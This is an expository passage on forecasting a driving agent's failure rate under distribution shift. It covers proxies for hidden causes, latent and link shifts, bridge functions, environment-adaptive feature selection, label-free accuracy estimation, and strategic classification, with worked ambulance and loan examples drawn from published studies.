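The symbol ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, because only the frequency of the hidden cause differs between the domains. For a large vehicle in the ambulance example, the old probabilities of failure and success are 0.155 and 0.845. The ratios P_t(u) / P_s(u) are 0.10/0.02 = 5 with an ambulance and 0.90/0.98 = 0.918 without one. Multiplying 0.155 by 5 and 0.845 by 0.918 gives about 0.78 in both cases, so the new failure rate is 50 percent.

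The engineer can compute the ratios from the inputs alone. The share of states with a large vehicle has risen from 0.116 to 0.18, a factor of 1.55, and the share without one has fallen from 0.884 to 0.82, a factor of 0.93. Each factor is an average of the two unknown ratios, weighted by P_s(u | x), which gives two equations to solve for them. When the frequencies change again, the engineer only has to solve the equations again, without retraining the model.

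The remaining problem is to find P_s(u | x) and P_s(y | x, u) without observing U. When all the variables are categories, the method has these steps:

1. Fix a value c of the concept. Build a matrix A from the probabilities of each pair of input and proxy values, and a matrix B from the probabilities that the same pairs occur together with a particular outcome y.
2. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A⁻¹B. Each hidden group contributes to both matrices, but its contribution to B is smaller by its own outcome rate, P(y | c, u). The eigenvalues are these outcome rates, and the eigenvectors give the proxy link P(W | U).
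3. Invert the proxy link to turn P_s(W | x) into P_s(u | x), as in the smoking example.
4. Use the same link to separate the outcome rates of the hidden groups at each x, then apply the adjustment formula.

The calculation finds the groups but doesn't label them, so we can't tell which one has the ambulances. This doesn't affect the forecast, because the formula adds up all the groups.

The inputs and the proxy each need at least as many categories as the hidden cause, and the groups must have different outcome rates. The proxy must also be independent of everything else given the hidden cause. For a driving agent, the concept could be its chosen action, if the action and the presence of an ambulance together determine whether the agent fails. Vehicle size could be the proxy only if the agent ignores size when choosing an action.

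The *positivity* condition also requires every value of the hidden cause that occurs in the target to occur in the source. The simulator without ambulances violates this condition because its P_s(u) is zero for ambulances. The ratio P_t(u) / P_s(u) would therefore be infinite, and the simulator contains no failures near ambulances to learn from. The source data must come from streets with at least a few ambulances.

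Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the method in a simulation designed to make an unadapted model fail. One of two hidden groups grew from 10 percent of cases in the source to 90 percent in the target. When they sorted the inputs into two categories, adaptation reduced the typical error in the predicted probabilities from 0.194 to 0.056. For continuous inputs, they replaced the matrix calculation with a neural network that had the same causal structure. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

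| Method | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.956 | 0.686 |
| Correction for covariate shift | 0.911 | 0.327 |
| Correction for label shift | 0.956 | 0.685 |
| Correction for latent shift, hidden groups inferred | 0.943 | 0.813 |
| Correction for latent shift, hidden groups known in the source | 0.784 | 0.917 |
| Training on labelled target data | 0.761 | 0.919 |

If the hidden groups are known, the adjustment formula performs almost as well as training on target data, so most of the remaining loss comes from having to infer the groups. A similar network without the causal structure reached only 0.673 in the target. The proxy in this test was very noisy, and at that noise level a continuous version of the matrix method did worse than no adaptation.

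### Skipping the hidden groups

Tsai and colleagues avoid inferring the hidden groups by using a bridge function. In the source domain, they look for a function h of the proxy and the concept that satisfies

E_s[Y | c, x] = Σ_w h(w, c) · P_s(w | c, x)

and then apply it in the target:

E_t[Y | x] = Σ_{w,c} h(w, c) · P_t(w, c | x)

Averaged over the proxy values that occur with a given u, h equals the expected outcome for that u. A latent shift changes neither how the proxy depends on u nor that expected outcome, so the same h works in both domains. The hidden cause can be continuous, and the method doesn't require knowing how many values it has. But it does need unlabelled target data that include the proxy and the concept as well as the inputs, and it assumes completeness and positivity.

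On the simulated task from the earlier work, this method's AUROC stayed nearly constant as the smaller group grew from 10 to 90 percent. In another test, the inputs were pictures of simple shapes and the hidden cause was their rotation. The method's error stayed close to that of a model trained on target data, even when the target pictures mostly had rotations that were rare in the source.

If there is no concept variable, several source domains can take its place. Tsai and colleagues then look for one function m that fits all of them:

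E_r[Y | x] = Σ_w m(w, x) · P_r(w | x) for every source domain r

Two cities have otherwise identical streets. In the first, large vehicles are visible in 11.6 percent of states and the agent fails in 2 percent. In the second, large vehicles are visible in 18 percent and the agent fails in 10 percent. The only m that fits both cities is 1.125 for a large vehicle and −0.125 for none. In a third city, where 26 percent of states have a large vehicle, the forecast failure rate is 0.26 × 1.125 − 0.74 × 0.125 = 20 percent. This forecast is correct if the difference between the cities comes from ambulances, because ambulances in 20 percent of states would result in large vehicles in exactly 26 percent. The engineer can make the forecast without knowing how often ambulances are large or that ambulances are the problem.

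For a hidden cause with k values, this takes at least k source domains and a proxy with at least k categories. In the wave-shaped counterexample that Tsai and colleagues give for a continuous hidden cause, u is an angle between −π and π, and its density in domain r is (1 + cos(ru)) / 2π. Suppose that a candidate bridge function is wrong by cos((k + 1)u) at each angle. Its average error in domain r is

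∫ cos((k + 1)u) · (1 + cos(ru)) / 2π du

which is zero in each of the domains 1 to k, because cosines of different frequencies cancel out over a full circle. In domain k + 1 the frequencies match, and the average error is ½. The example depends on an error that oscillates ever faster, and Tsai and colleagues expect the error to shrink with more domains if it varies smoothly.

The multi-domain version had AUROCs of 0.885, 0.932 and 0.857 on three simulated tasks with three source domains each. A model trained on the pooled source data had AUROCs of 0.803, 0.894 and 0.848. The gain was small on the last task, where even training on target data gave only 0.888.

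Adaptation had mixed results on real chest X-rays. Tsai and colleagues resampled the patients so that 10 percent of the women and 90 percent of the men in the source data had an X-ray without abnormal findings. A model could then use signs of the patient's sex as a shortcut, which stopped working when the proportions changed. With the radiologist's report as the concept and the patient's age as the proxy, adaptation recovered much of the lost performance. Without the report, and with two source domains at 10 and 20 percent, it did no better than similar models that used only source data. The researchers suggest the domains may have been too few or too similar for the amount of noise.

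When the domains are similar, small errors in the measured failure rates cause large errors in the forecast. The two-city calculation forecasts the failure rate of a city with ambulances in 20 percent of states as 2.25 times the second city's rate minus 1.25 times the first's. If ambulances were present in 2 and 3 percent of states in the two cities, instead of 2 and 10, the weights would be 18 and −17. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the second city's failure rate would then shift the forecast by 1.8 points.

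### Inputs that give the hidden cause away

The method in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) needs only one proxy, no concept, and only the inputs from the target. In place of the missing data, it assumes that for each value of the hidden cause, some input makes that value more likely than all the others combined. If each value has probability at least η at its corresponding input, the error in the inferred P(u | x) is at most of the order of (1 − η) / (2η − 1).

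For example, if nearly every vehicle in an ambulance bay is an ambulance, we can learn how large ambulances are from the sizes recorded there, without a second proxy. Vehicle size alone would not meet the condition, because only 15.5 percent of large vehicles in the original example were ambulances. Adding colour raised this to 62 percent, but (1 − η) / (2η − 1) is then about 1.6, which is too large to usefully bound a probability. Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 as the number of informative inputs grows. That is plausible for images or long records, but less so when the hidden cause leaves few traces in the data.

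Their method trains a separate predictor for each inferred group, with most of the network shared, and reweights the predictors for the target domain. In a simulation with three hidden groups, it was right in 89.6 percent of cases, compared with 48.4 percent for ordinary training. Three competing methods had access to the true groups during training but trained a single predictor to work everywhere. None exceeded 52.3 percent. One fixed predictor can't suit both the training and target domains when the right answer for a given input depends on how common each group is.

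The gains were smaller on five tasks with American census data. They ranged from 0.3 percentage points for predicting whether people had moved house to 10.6 points for predicting long commutes, a task for which the researchers had to create an artificial proxy. In the employment task, the hidden variable was disability, which went from 5 to 95 percent of cases, and the proxies included public insurance coverage. Accuracy on that task rose from 67.0 to 70.9 percent.

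### Causes that the proxy cannot tell apart

Completeness fails if two values of the hidden cause give the proxy the same distribution. Rahiminasab and colleagues group such values into *latent equivalence classes*. If ambulances and delivery vans come in the same range of sizes, they form one class, and the remaining traffic forms another. In each domain z, the proxy's distribution is then a mixture over the classes:

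P(W | x, z) = Σ_j π_j(x, z) · P_j(W)

where P_j is the distribution of the proxy in class j, and π_j is the share of that class among cases with inputs x. Arrange these shares in a matrix with a row for each source domain and a column for each class. If its rank equals the number of classes, the source domains mix the classes in enough different ways to replace completeness.

The proof holds even if the bridge function is not unique. Many functions may fit all the source domains, but any two that make the same predictions in every source domain must also make the same predictions in the target, because the target's mixture of classes is a weighted sum of the mixtures in the sources.

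They can still agree on a wrong answer if members of the same class have different failure rates. Suppose ambulances and vans together are present in 4 percent of states in one city and 20 percent in a second, and half of them are ambulances in both cities. The agent fails only near ambulances, so its failure rates are 2 and 10 percent. In a third city, the combined share is again 20 percent, but nine in ten are ambulances. The mix of vehicle sizes is the same as in the second city, so the forecast is 10 percent, but the true rate is 18 percent.

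Rahiminasab and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call compatibility, which requires the proxy to reflect the differences in the hidden cause that matter for the outcome. Their formula covers only the source domains, where the condition always holds with two cities and two classes. The forecast is right only if the condition also holds in the target. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can test this directly, but they suggest that the condition may be failing if better proxies or more varied domains make the domains easier to distinguish without improving predictions in the target.

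Their practical method chooses the cases for which it is most useful to buy a proxy reading, such as an expert's opinion. The table compares its mean squared error at the largest shift in each data set with three alternatives:

| Data | New method | Method of Tsai and colleagues | Ordinary training with a few target labels | Training with all target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, continuous proxy | 0.402 | 1.093 | 0.728 | 0.197 |
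| Simulated, categorical proxy | 0.222 | 0.411 | 0.279 | 0.110 |
| Rotated shapes | 0.946 | 1.071 | 1.256 | 0.449 |
| Infant health | 0.067 | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.066 |
| Census records | 0.132 | 0.150 | 0.158 | 0.128 |

At the smallest shift, one of the simpler methods did slightly better on three of the five data sets. The experiments do not isolate the theorem's benefit, because two in five of the new method's queries also returned the outcome, while the method of Tsai and colleagues received no outcome labels. The hidden cause and the proxy were artificial in all five data sets, including the two with real patients and census respondents.

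### Forecasting for a place known only through its proxy

A company may want to know how often a new software version would fail in a city where it has never driven. Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, show how to estimate an effect of this kind from several source domains and nothing but the proxy in the target. With A for the software version, E for the source domains and F for failure, their formula is

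P_t(F = 1 | do(a)) = P(F = 1 | E, a) · P(W | E, a)⁺ · P_t(W)

The first factor is a row with the version's failure rate in each source city. The second is a generalised inverse of a matrix with one column per source city, which holds the proxy's frequencies in the states where that version drove. The last is a column with the proxy's frequencies in the new city. With the figures from the two-city example, the product is again 20 percent, but it now has a causal meaning. It is the failure rate the version would have if it drove everywhere in the third city, even if the company had used it mainly near hospitals in the first two.

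The rank of the matrix of proxy frequencies must be at least the number of values the hidden cause can take. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues show with a counterexample that without this condition the data generally do not determine the effect. They also found that errors grow as the matrix gets closer to violating the condition. The matrix contains only observed quantities, so an engineer can measure how close it is to violating the condition and discard unreliable forecasts. In simulations with 20,000 observations and two source domains, their two estimators estimated a probability with average errors of 0.040 and 0.058.

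Another test used searches from the travel site Expedia to predict how often users click on a hotel when it is at the top of the list. The hidden cause is the hotel's quality, since better hotels tend to rank higher, and price serves as its proxy. For some searches, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order, which removes the confounding and gives the true effect for comparison. The method used the ordinary, non-random searches for 25 source hotels, and its forecasts for 18 other hotels were off by 0.044 on average. Simply using the click rate at the top of the list in the source data gave an error of 0.051, so the improvement was small.

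### Changes that bypass the hidden cause

All these methods attribute the change in the proxy to the hidden cause. Suppose ambulances are still present in 2 percent of states, but drivers buy bigger cars, so that large vehicles are visible in 16.5 percent of states without an ambulance, up from 10 percent. Large vehicles are then visible in 18 percent of all states, the same as after the hospital opened. The engineer would again estimate that ambulances are present in 10 percent of states and forecast a failure rate of 50 percent at large vehicles, but the true rate would be 10 percent. Unlabelled data on vehicle size cannot distinguish the two cases, however much of it the engineer collects.

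The relation between the hidden cause and the outcome must also stay the same, which rules out a new traffic rule or a retrained agent. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues make one exception by letting a domain directly affect the factor under study, as when a company installs new software in more of its cars in one city, but neither the proxy nor the outcome may depend on the domain in any other way. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues say their assumptions are typically untestable because nobody observes the hidden cause.

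A second proxy can expose some violations. If ambulances had become more common, bright colours would also appear in 18 percent of states. If only ordinary cars had become larger, bright colours would stay at 11.6 percent, and the two estimates would conflict. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because a new fleet of large, bright delivery vans could raise both shares. An oracle could settle the question by checking 100 states that contain a large vehicle. It should find about 50 failures if ambulances have become more common and about 10 if ordinary cars have become larger.

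## When the link between proxy and hidden cause changes

Suppose the ambulance service replaces most of its vans with ordinary cars, so that the share of ambulances that are large falls from 90 percent to 20 percent. Ambulances are still present in 2 percent of states, and the agent still fails exactly when one is present. Flagging large vehicles now catches only 20 percent of the failures. This is a link shift, because P(W | U) has changed. A change among the other vehicles is also a link shift. For instance, more delivery trucks would have the same effect as the larger cars in the earlier example.

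The table compares both changes with the original streets and with the latent shift that followed the new hospital:

| | Share of states with a large vehicle | Failure rate at large vehicles | Failure rate elsewhere | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original streets | 11.6% | 15.5% | 0.23% | 90% |
| Most ambulances are small | 10.2% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 20% |
| More delivery trucks | 18% | 10% | 0.24% | 90% |
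| More ambulances | 18% | 50% | 1.2% | 90% |

More trucks lead to more false alarms, and smaller ambulances lead to missed failures, which can be much worse. If a failure is 50 times as bad as a request for help, asking at large vehicles originally gave a total penalty of 2,160 per 10,000 states. With small ambulances, there are 1,020 requests and 160 failures, so the penalty is 1,020 + 160 × 50 = 9,020, only slightly better than the 10,000 for never asking.

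As with the larger cars, unlabelled recordings of vehicle size cannot show whether there are more trucks or more ambulances. When ambulances are small, an engineer who assumed a latent shift would wrongly calculate that ambulances had fallen to 0.25 percent of states, and would expect one failure in about 3,600 unflagged states. The true rate is one in 56. Using an oracle to check only flagged states can also be misleading, because it would find about 4 failures per 100 instead of 16. Checking 500 unflagged states would reveal the problem, with about nine failures instead of one.

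### When a proxy stops helping

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, ask when a predictor should use a proxy at all. Their general result is that no fixed set of features is best in every setting if some causes of the outcome are unobserved. A proxy improves predictions as long as its link to the hidden cause holds, and can make them worse once a shift disrupts that link. They illustrate this with a small model:

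Y = U + C + ε_Y

W = U − C + ε_W

Here U is the hidden cause, C is an observed cause, and W is the proxy. (Zuo and Wang call these C₁, C₂ and X.) U, C and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

The best forecast of Y from C alone is C. Its error is U + ε_Y, so its mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. The proxy helps because W + C = U + ε_W, which is a noisy measurement of the hidden cause. Because U and ε_W have equal variance, the best estimate of U is half of that measurement. The best forecast of Y is therefore C + (W + C)/2, or 1.5C + 0.5W. Its error is U/2 − ε_W/2 + ε_Y, so its mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5.

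If these coefficients stay fixed in a new setting where the proxy has extra noise of variance v, the error of the predictor with the proxy rises to 1.5 + v/4, while the error of the predictor without it stays at 2. Using the proxy therefore increases the error once v exceeds 2.

In this model, the proxy is still worth keeping if the mean of the hidden cause U shifts or if U or C becomes noisier. If the mean of U shifts by δ, the error grows by δ² without the proxy but only by δ²/4 with it, because the proxy accounts for half of the shift. Extra variation in C affects neither error.

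### Shifts that look the same in the inputs

Suppose instead that the extra noise has variance 4, and that it may affect either the hidden cause or the proxy. The average squared errors are:

| | Without the proxy | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise on the hidden cause | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise on the proxy | 2 | 2.5 |

The predictor should keep the proxy in the first kind of shift and drop it in the second. But in both, C has variance 1, W has variance 7, and their covariance is −1. Normal distributions with the same means, variances and covariances are identical, so no rule that uses only unlabelled features can be right in both cases, however much data it has. Unlabelled features are also not enough to refit the coefficients, because the best weight on W + C would be 5/6 after the first shift and 1/6 after the second.

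An engineer has to rely on knowledge of what probably changed. If p is the probability that the noise affected the proxy, dropping the proxy gives an expected error of 6 − 4p, and keeping it gives 2.5 whatever p is. Dropping it lowers the expected error only if p is above 87.5 percent. This cutoff declines for larger shifts, but never below 75 percent. In this model, suspecting that the proxy has become unreliable is not enough reason to discard it.

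The ambiguity also affects averages, as with the trucks and ambulances. Raising the mean of either U or W by 3 raises the average proxy reading by 3. Predicting with the proxy gives an error of 3.75 in both cases. Predicting without it gives an error of 11 if the hidden cause moved and 2 if only the proxy did.

Zuo and Wang prove a condition under which unlabelled features are enough to determine which set of features is best. Their result covers linear causal models in which shifts move the means of variables or add independent noise to them. Each shift changes the means, variances and correlations of the observed features. The condition is that any two shifts that change these statistics in the same way also have the same effect on the outcome's mean and on its covariance with the features. It can fail only because of a hidden cause, since a shift in an observed feature always changes that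 feature directly, while a shift in a hidden cause is visible only through its proxies.

### Learning when to drop a proxy

If the shifts that matter leave different traces, an algorithm can learn to tell them apart. Zuo and Wang's method, *environment-adaptive covariate selection*, learns from labelled data collected in many environments, such as cities or days:

1. Pool the data from all environments and fit one predictor for each candidate set of features.
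2. Measure the error of each predictor in each environment.
3. Summarise each environment by the means, standard deviations and correlations of its features, without using the outcomes.
4. Train a selector, such as a small decision tree, to choose a predictor from the summary so that the average error is as low as possible.
5. In a new environment, compute the summary from a batch of unlabelled cases, then use the predictor that the selector prefers or a weighted average of several.

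In simulations based on the model above, the shifts moved the mean of U, added noise to C, or added noise to W, and each type affects the data differently. With 20 training environments for each type of shift, the method had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always keeping the proxy and 3.38 for always dropping it.

The training data must include environments in which the link between the proxy and the hidden cause changed. When none of the training environments had shifted, the method had the same error as always keeping the proxy, 2.42. But the training shifts can be milder than those in the test. Training on shifts up to half as large gave an error of 2.10. With only five environments per type of shift and very noisy outcomes, the method had an error of 2.80, worse than the 2.49 from always keeping the proxy.

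Zuo and Wang also prove that the selector approaches the best one available as the numbers of environments and cases grow, if new environments come from the same distribution as the old ones. One term in their bound is

2B √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

where B is the largest possible loss, m is the number of environments, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For 50 environments and 95 percent confidence, this term alone is about 0.35B. The guarantee therefore promises little to a company with records from a handful of cities.

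A more flexible approach lets every coefficient depend on the environment's summary, so the weight on a proxy can decline gradually as the proxy gets noisier. In the basic simulation, this *contextual predictor* had an error of 1.81, compared with 2.11 for selecting features. But it has more to learn, and it has to extrapolate when a new environment is unlike the old ones. With eight irrelevant features added, its error was 3.02, compared with 2.15 for selection. When the training data contained no shifts, the errors were 3.45 for the contextual predictor and 2.42 for selection.

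The flexible approach also performed best on records of hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C. Each method predicted rentals from four weather features, with each of 730 days treated as an environment. The average squared error was 35.08 for ordinary least squares, 33.78 for environment-adaptive selection and 30.37 for the contextual predictor. In every round of testing, tuning favoured a weighted average of predictors over a single predictor, so environment-adaptive selection's 4 percent improvement over least squares came from blending feature sets. The result is evidence that adapting to the day helps, but the hidden causes on those days are unknown, so it does not establish that broken links between proxies and hidden causes were the reason.

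On American census data, with states as environments and income as the outcome, the three methods had errors between 0.613 and 0.617, and the differences were small compared with the variation between rounds of testing. The contextual predictor extrapolated poorly to Alaska when it used a summary of simple averages and spreads, because Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states. The predictor's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for selection and 0.78 for least squares.

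### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating how often a model fails in a new setting is, in general, no easier than adapting the model to that setting. Even someone who knows the full distribution of inputs and outcomes in the old setting, and the full distribution of inputs in the new one, can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new setting only if assumptions about the shift fully determine P(Y | X) there.

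Estimating accuracy for every possible classifier is as hard as finding the best classifier. Suppose two versions of P(Y | X) fit everything that is known but disagree about the outcomes for some group of inputs. If two classifiers give different answers only for that group, the gap between their accuracies depends on which version is true, so at least one of the accuracies is unknown.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with covariate shift and label shift, which can produce the same inputs but imply different error rates. The ambulance example adds a third possibility. Large vehicles have become more common, rising from 11.6 to 18 percent of states:

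- Under covariate shift, the failure rate for each vehicle size stays the same, and the agent now fails in 0.18 × 15.5 + 0.82 × 0.23 = 3 percent of states.
- Under label shift, failures have become more common while the vehicles involved look the same, and the agent fails in 10 percent.
- If the cause is more delivery trucks, it still fails in 2 percent.

A method that gives the right answer under one of these assumptions must give a wrong one under the others.

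Some methods may still work for particular shifts. Garg and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold on familiar data so that the share of cases below it equals the known error rate. The estimated error rate on new data is then the share of cases below the same threshold. On most of their benchmarks, the estimates were off by less than 6 percentage points on average.

The paper also describes an artificial problem in which the method remains exact under a kind of link shift. One feature always determines the class. A second, spurious feature usually agrees with it, but how often it agrees varies between settings. All the classifier's errors, and all its predictions below the threshold, occur where the spurious feature points to the wrong class, so the error rate and the share of predictions below the threshold change in proportion. This depends on the first feature keeping the same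 distribution within each class. If its range shrinks, the method overestimates accuracy.

### New instruments and new populations

Knowing why the link between a proxy and its hidden cause might change helps an engineer choose among assumptions that can't be tested with the data. Zuo and Wang mention laboratory measurements as proxies for a patient's physiological state, and survey answers as proxies for people's preferences. Either proxy can weaken when people change how they measure or report something, even if the hidden cause stays the same.

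A change of instrument is often the easiest change to correct for. Suppose the agent gets a new camera that reports the wrong vehicle size in 20 percent of states, at random. It registers a large vehicle in 74 percent of states with an ambulance and 26 percent of the others, or 27 percent of all states. Using the old proxy link, an engineer would infer that ambulances are present in 21 percent of states. But the engineer can measure the 20 percent error rate by running both cameras side by side, without identifying ambulances. With the corrected link, the estimate returns to 2 percent. This correction works if the new camera's errors depend only on what the old one would have recorded. If flashing lights caused the new camera to make more errors, the engineer would need examples of ambulances.

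A new population can change the link even if the instrument stays the same. For example, ambulances in another country may be motorcycles. Whether this counts as link shift depends partly on how finely the hidden cause is defined. If U only records whether an ambulance is present, a change in the mix of ambulances alters P(W | U). If U distinguishes vans, cars and motorcycles, the same change is a latent shift, and the methods for latent shift may apply. Those methods would need training data that contain all three types and proxies that differ between them.

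Accuracy is harder to estimate when the test data include groups that are missing from the training data. Garg and colleagues tested this on four image data sets by changing which subtypes made up each class. Their threshold method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the data set, when the subtypes were the same as in training, and by 7 to 18 points when the subtypes were new. Every competing method also did worse on new subtypes. In one comparison, tuning a competitor on labelled examples of other shifts reduced its error on new subtypes from 24 to 13 points, but the threshold method's error was 10 points without tuning.

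### People who alter a proxy because it is watched

Nobody gains by disguising an ambulance. But a loan applicant gains by looking like someone who will repay, and so has a reason to change whatever features a lender's model uses. *Strategic classification* is the study of prediction when people respond to the rule in this way. (A forecast can also change the outcome itself, as when doctors treat the patients it flags, which is a separate problem.)

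*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a proxy for success at school: the number of books in the parents' home. If a school used it for admissions, parents could simply buy books. In the paper's model, the school publishes a rule first, and each applicant then decides whether to change their features. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so applicants will make a change that gets them accepted if it costs less than 2.

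Suppose, with invented prices, that the school wants pupils from homes with more than 100 books, and that each extra book costs 0.04. Parents will buy up to 49 books. If the school requires 101, a family with 52 can get in. If it requires 150, only families that started with more than 100 will reach that number. The school then admits exactly the pupils it wants, but many of their families have to buy books they don't need.

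This works because everyone pays the same price for books. If books cost some families only 0.02 each, those families will buy up to 99 and can go from 51 to 150. The number of books then reflects wealth as well as the family's interest in reading. Hardt and colleagues give efficient, nearly optimal algorithms for costs like the price of books, where reaching a state costs the same whatever route a person takes. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable unless P = NP. They also tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian review site, using simulated responses from the spammers. It beat a standard classifier even when the simulated spammers altered their messages only a little and the algorithm's cost estimates were wrong.

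Changing a feature is harmless if the feature causes the outcome. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses this to separate *gaming*, which changes only the prediction, from *improvement*, which also changes the outcome. Suppose an employer favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. This encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions improve nobody's skill. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) notes that models of gaming assume that changing the features does not affect the outcome, for example because the two share a common cause. A proxy and the outcome it predicts share a hidden cause in this way.

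Whether people respond to a rule by gaming it or by improving depends on how much effort each takes, as well as on which features are causes. A test score does not cause knowledge, but if studying is the easiest way to raise the score, a rule based on it still leads people to learn. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is as hard as discovering which features are causes.

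### A proxy that AI made cheap to fake

Freelancer.com is a real case in which a proxy became much easier to alter. Workers on the site apply for short jobs with a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) scored how closely proposals for coding jobs were tailored to the job description, on a scale from 0 to 18. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application. Employers could see the proposal but not the effort, so effort was a hidden cause and tailoring was its proxy.

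Before language models came into wide use, each extra point of tailoring was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards the difference was −0.01 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.26. Effort still predicted successful completion about as well, with a coefficient of 0.050 before and 0.046 after. But in proposals written with the site's own AI tool, more effort was associated with less tailoring, not more as before. Galdin and Silbert found the same reversal when they compared proposals by the same worker.

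The average tailoring score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, while the average time per application fell from 1.47 to 1.08 minutes. Someone who saw only the proposals and trusted the old link would have wrongly concluded that applicants were trying harder. The completion results cover only hired workers, which may bias them, but this selection would have to have changed greatly to explain why the old relationship disappeared.

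Employers came to value tailoring less. In the earlier period, they treated a one-standard-deviation increase in a proposal's tailoring like a $26 cut in the bid, and in the later period like a $15 cut. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the April 2023 launch of the AI tool, using applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. It also fell for proposals written without the tool, because employers could not tell which proposals had used it.

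Employers turned to workers' reputation scores, which summarise past work on the site and are harder to fake. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between these scores and employers' replies rose by 22 percent. This shift may favour established workers over newcomers. Reputation may also be a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. In their simulation of a market without informative proposals, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

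### Designing for manipulation

A predictor can account from the start for how hard each feature is to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tried this in Kenya with 1,557 people and a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers first paid participants to change particular habits, to measure how hard each was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and average call length was easier to change than its variability. They then offered participants money if a model guessed from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners.

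When participants learned how the model worked, standard models performed 23 percent worse on average, while models that gave less weight to easily altered habits performed about 8 percent worse. Building the second kind required an experiment to measure how hard each habit was to change, and that difficulty can itself change, as it did for written proposals. Björkegren and colleagues also mention that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning them by 16 percent in a follow-up survey.

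The more drastic option is to drop every feature that is not a cause. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, compare the risks for a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. In their example, income affects repayment. Education does not, but it predicts repayment because both depend on socioeconomic status, which the bank cannot observe. They measure the loss by cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. After applicants have responded to the rule, this loss has three parts:

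- *incomplete information error*, from not knowing the hidden cause;
- *transfer error*, from using relationships that no longer hold;
- the randomness that remains even when all the causes are known.

A model that uses only income has no transfer error, because raising someone's income changes their chance of repayment as the model predicts. It lacks the information that education carried about the hidden cause, but Góis and colleagues prove that its total loss is at most H(U) + H(Y | X), the entropy of the hidden cause plus the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. If the hidden cause and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables, this is at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.39.

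A model that also uses education has no such limit on its loss. Suppose it has learned that applicants with a certain diploma repay 99 percent of the time, and then people who cannot repay start buying the diploma. Each default adds −ln 0.01 = 4.6 to the log loss. If the model had predicted repayment with 99.99 percent probability, each default would add 9.2, and this amount grows without bound as the predicted probability approaches 100 percent. The loss is unbounded partly because of how it is measured, since the share of wrong decisions cannot exceed 100 percent.

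The theorem compares worst cases, so it does not imply that the income-only model is usually better. If a diploma is too expensive to fake, leaving it out only discards information. In Góis and colleagues' simulations, a model that used the proxy made more errors when applicants were willing to spend more than the model assumed. The model restricted to the causal feature kept working, and it made no errors once applicants could afford to raise that feature enough to make repayment certain.

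## Whether to keep features that are not causes

A lender can predict repayment from education even though education doesn't cause repayment, and a failure predictor can use vehicle size even though large vehicles don't cause the driving agent's failures. Machine-learning researchers often call such features spurious and try to remove them. "Spurious" can mean either that a feature doesn't cause the outcome or that its relation to the outcome changes between settings, which are different properties.

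### Causes and stable relations

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from chance or a third variable rather than from cause and effect. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews 65 machine-learning papers and finds that very few rely on a causal definition. Researchers may instead call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, doesn't hold in new data, isn't one a person would use, or does social harm.

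Bell and Wang give an example of a useful spurious correlation. The tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. Lighting up the sky would not move the sea, but brightness could still predict the tides reasonably well. All four combinations of the two properties occur:

| | Stable relation | Relation that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Phase of the moon and tides | Class size and school results |
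| Not a cause | Brightness of the night and tides | Background and type of bird in Waterbirds |

The class-size example comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), which cites research finding that smaller classes helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California. Waterbirds is a set of images of birds pasted onto photographs of landscapes. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95 percent of water birds in the training images have a water background and 95 percent of land birds have a land background, while the test images split each type evenly between the two. A classifier that used only the background would be right 95 percent of the time in training and 50 percent in the test.

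A proxy for a hidden cause is usually not a cause of the outcome, but its stability depends on what changes. A link shift makes the proxy unstable. A latent shift also changes the proxy's relation to the outcome, but an engineer can often correct for that change.

### The argument for using only causes

Nastl and Hardt set out the theory behind causal-only prediction before testing it. It has three premises:

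1. The mechanism that produces the outcome from its causes is the same in every setting.
2. The model observes all of these causes.
3. The features themselves may change by any amount between settings.

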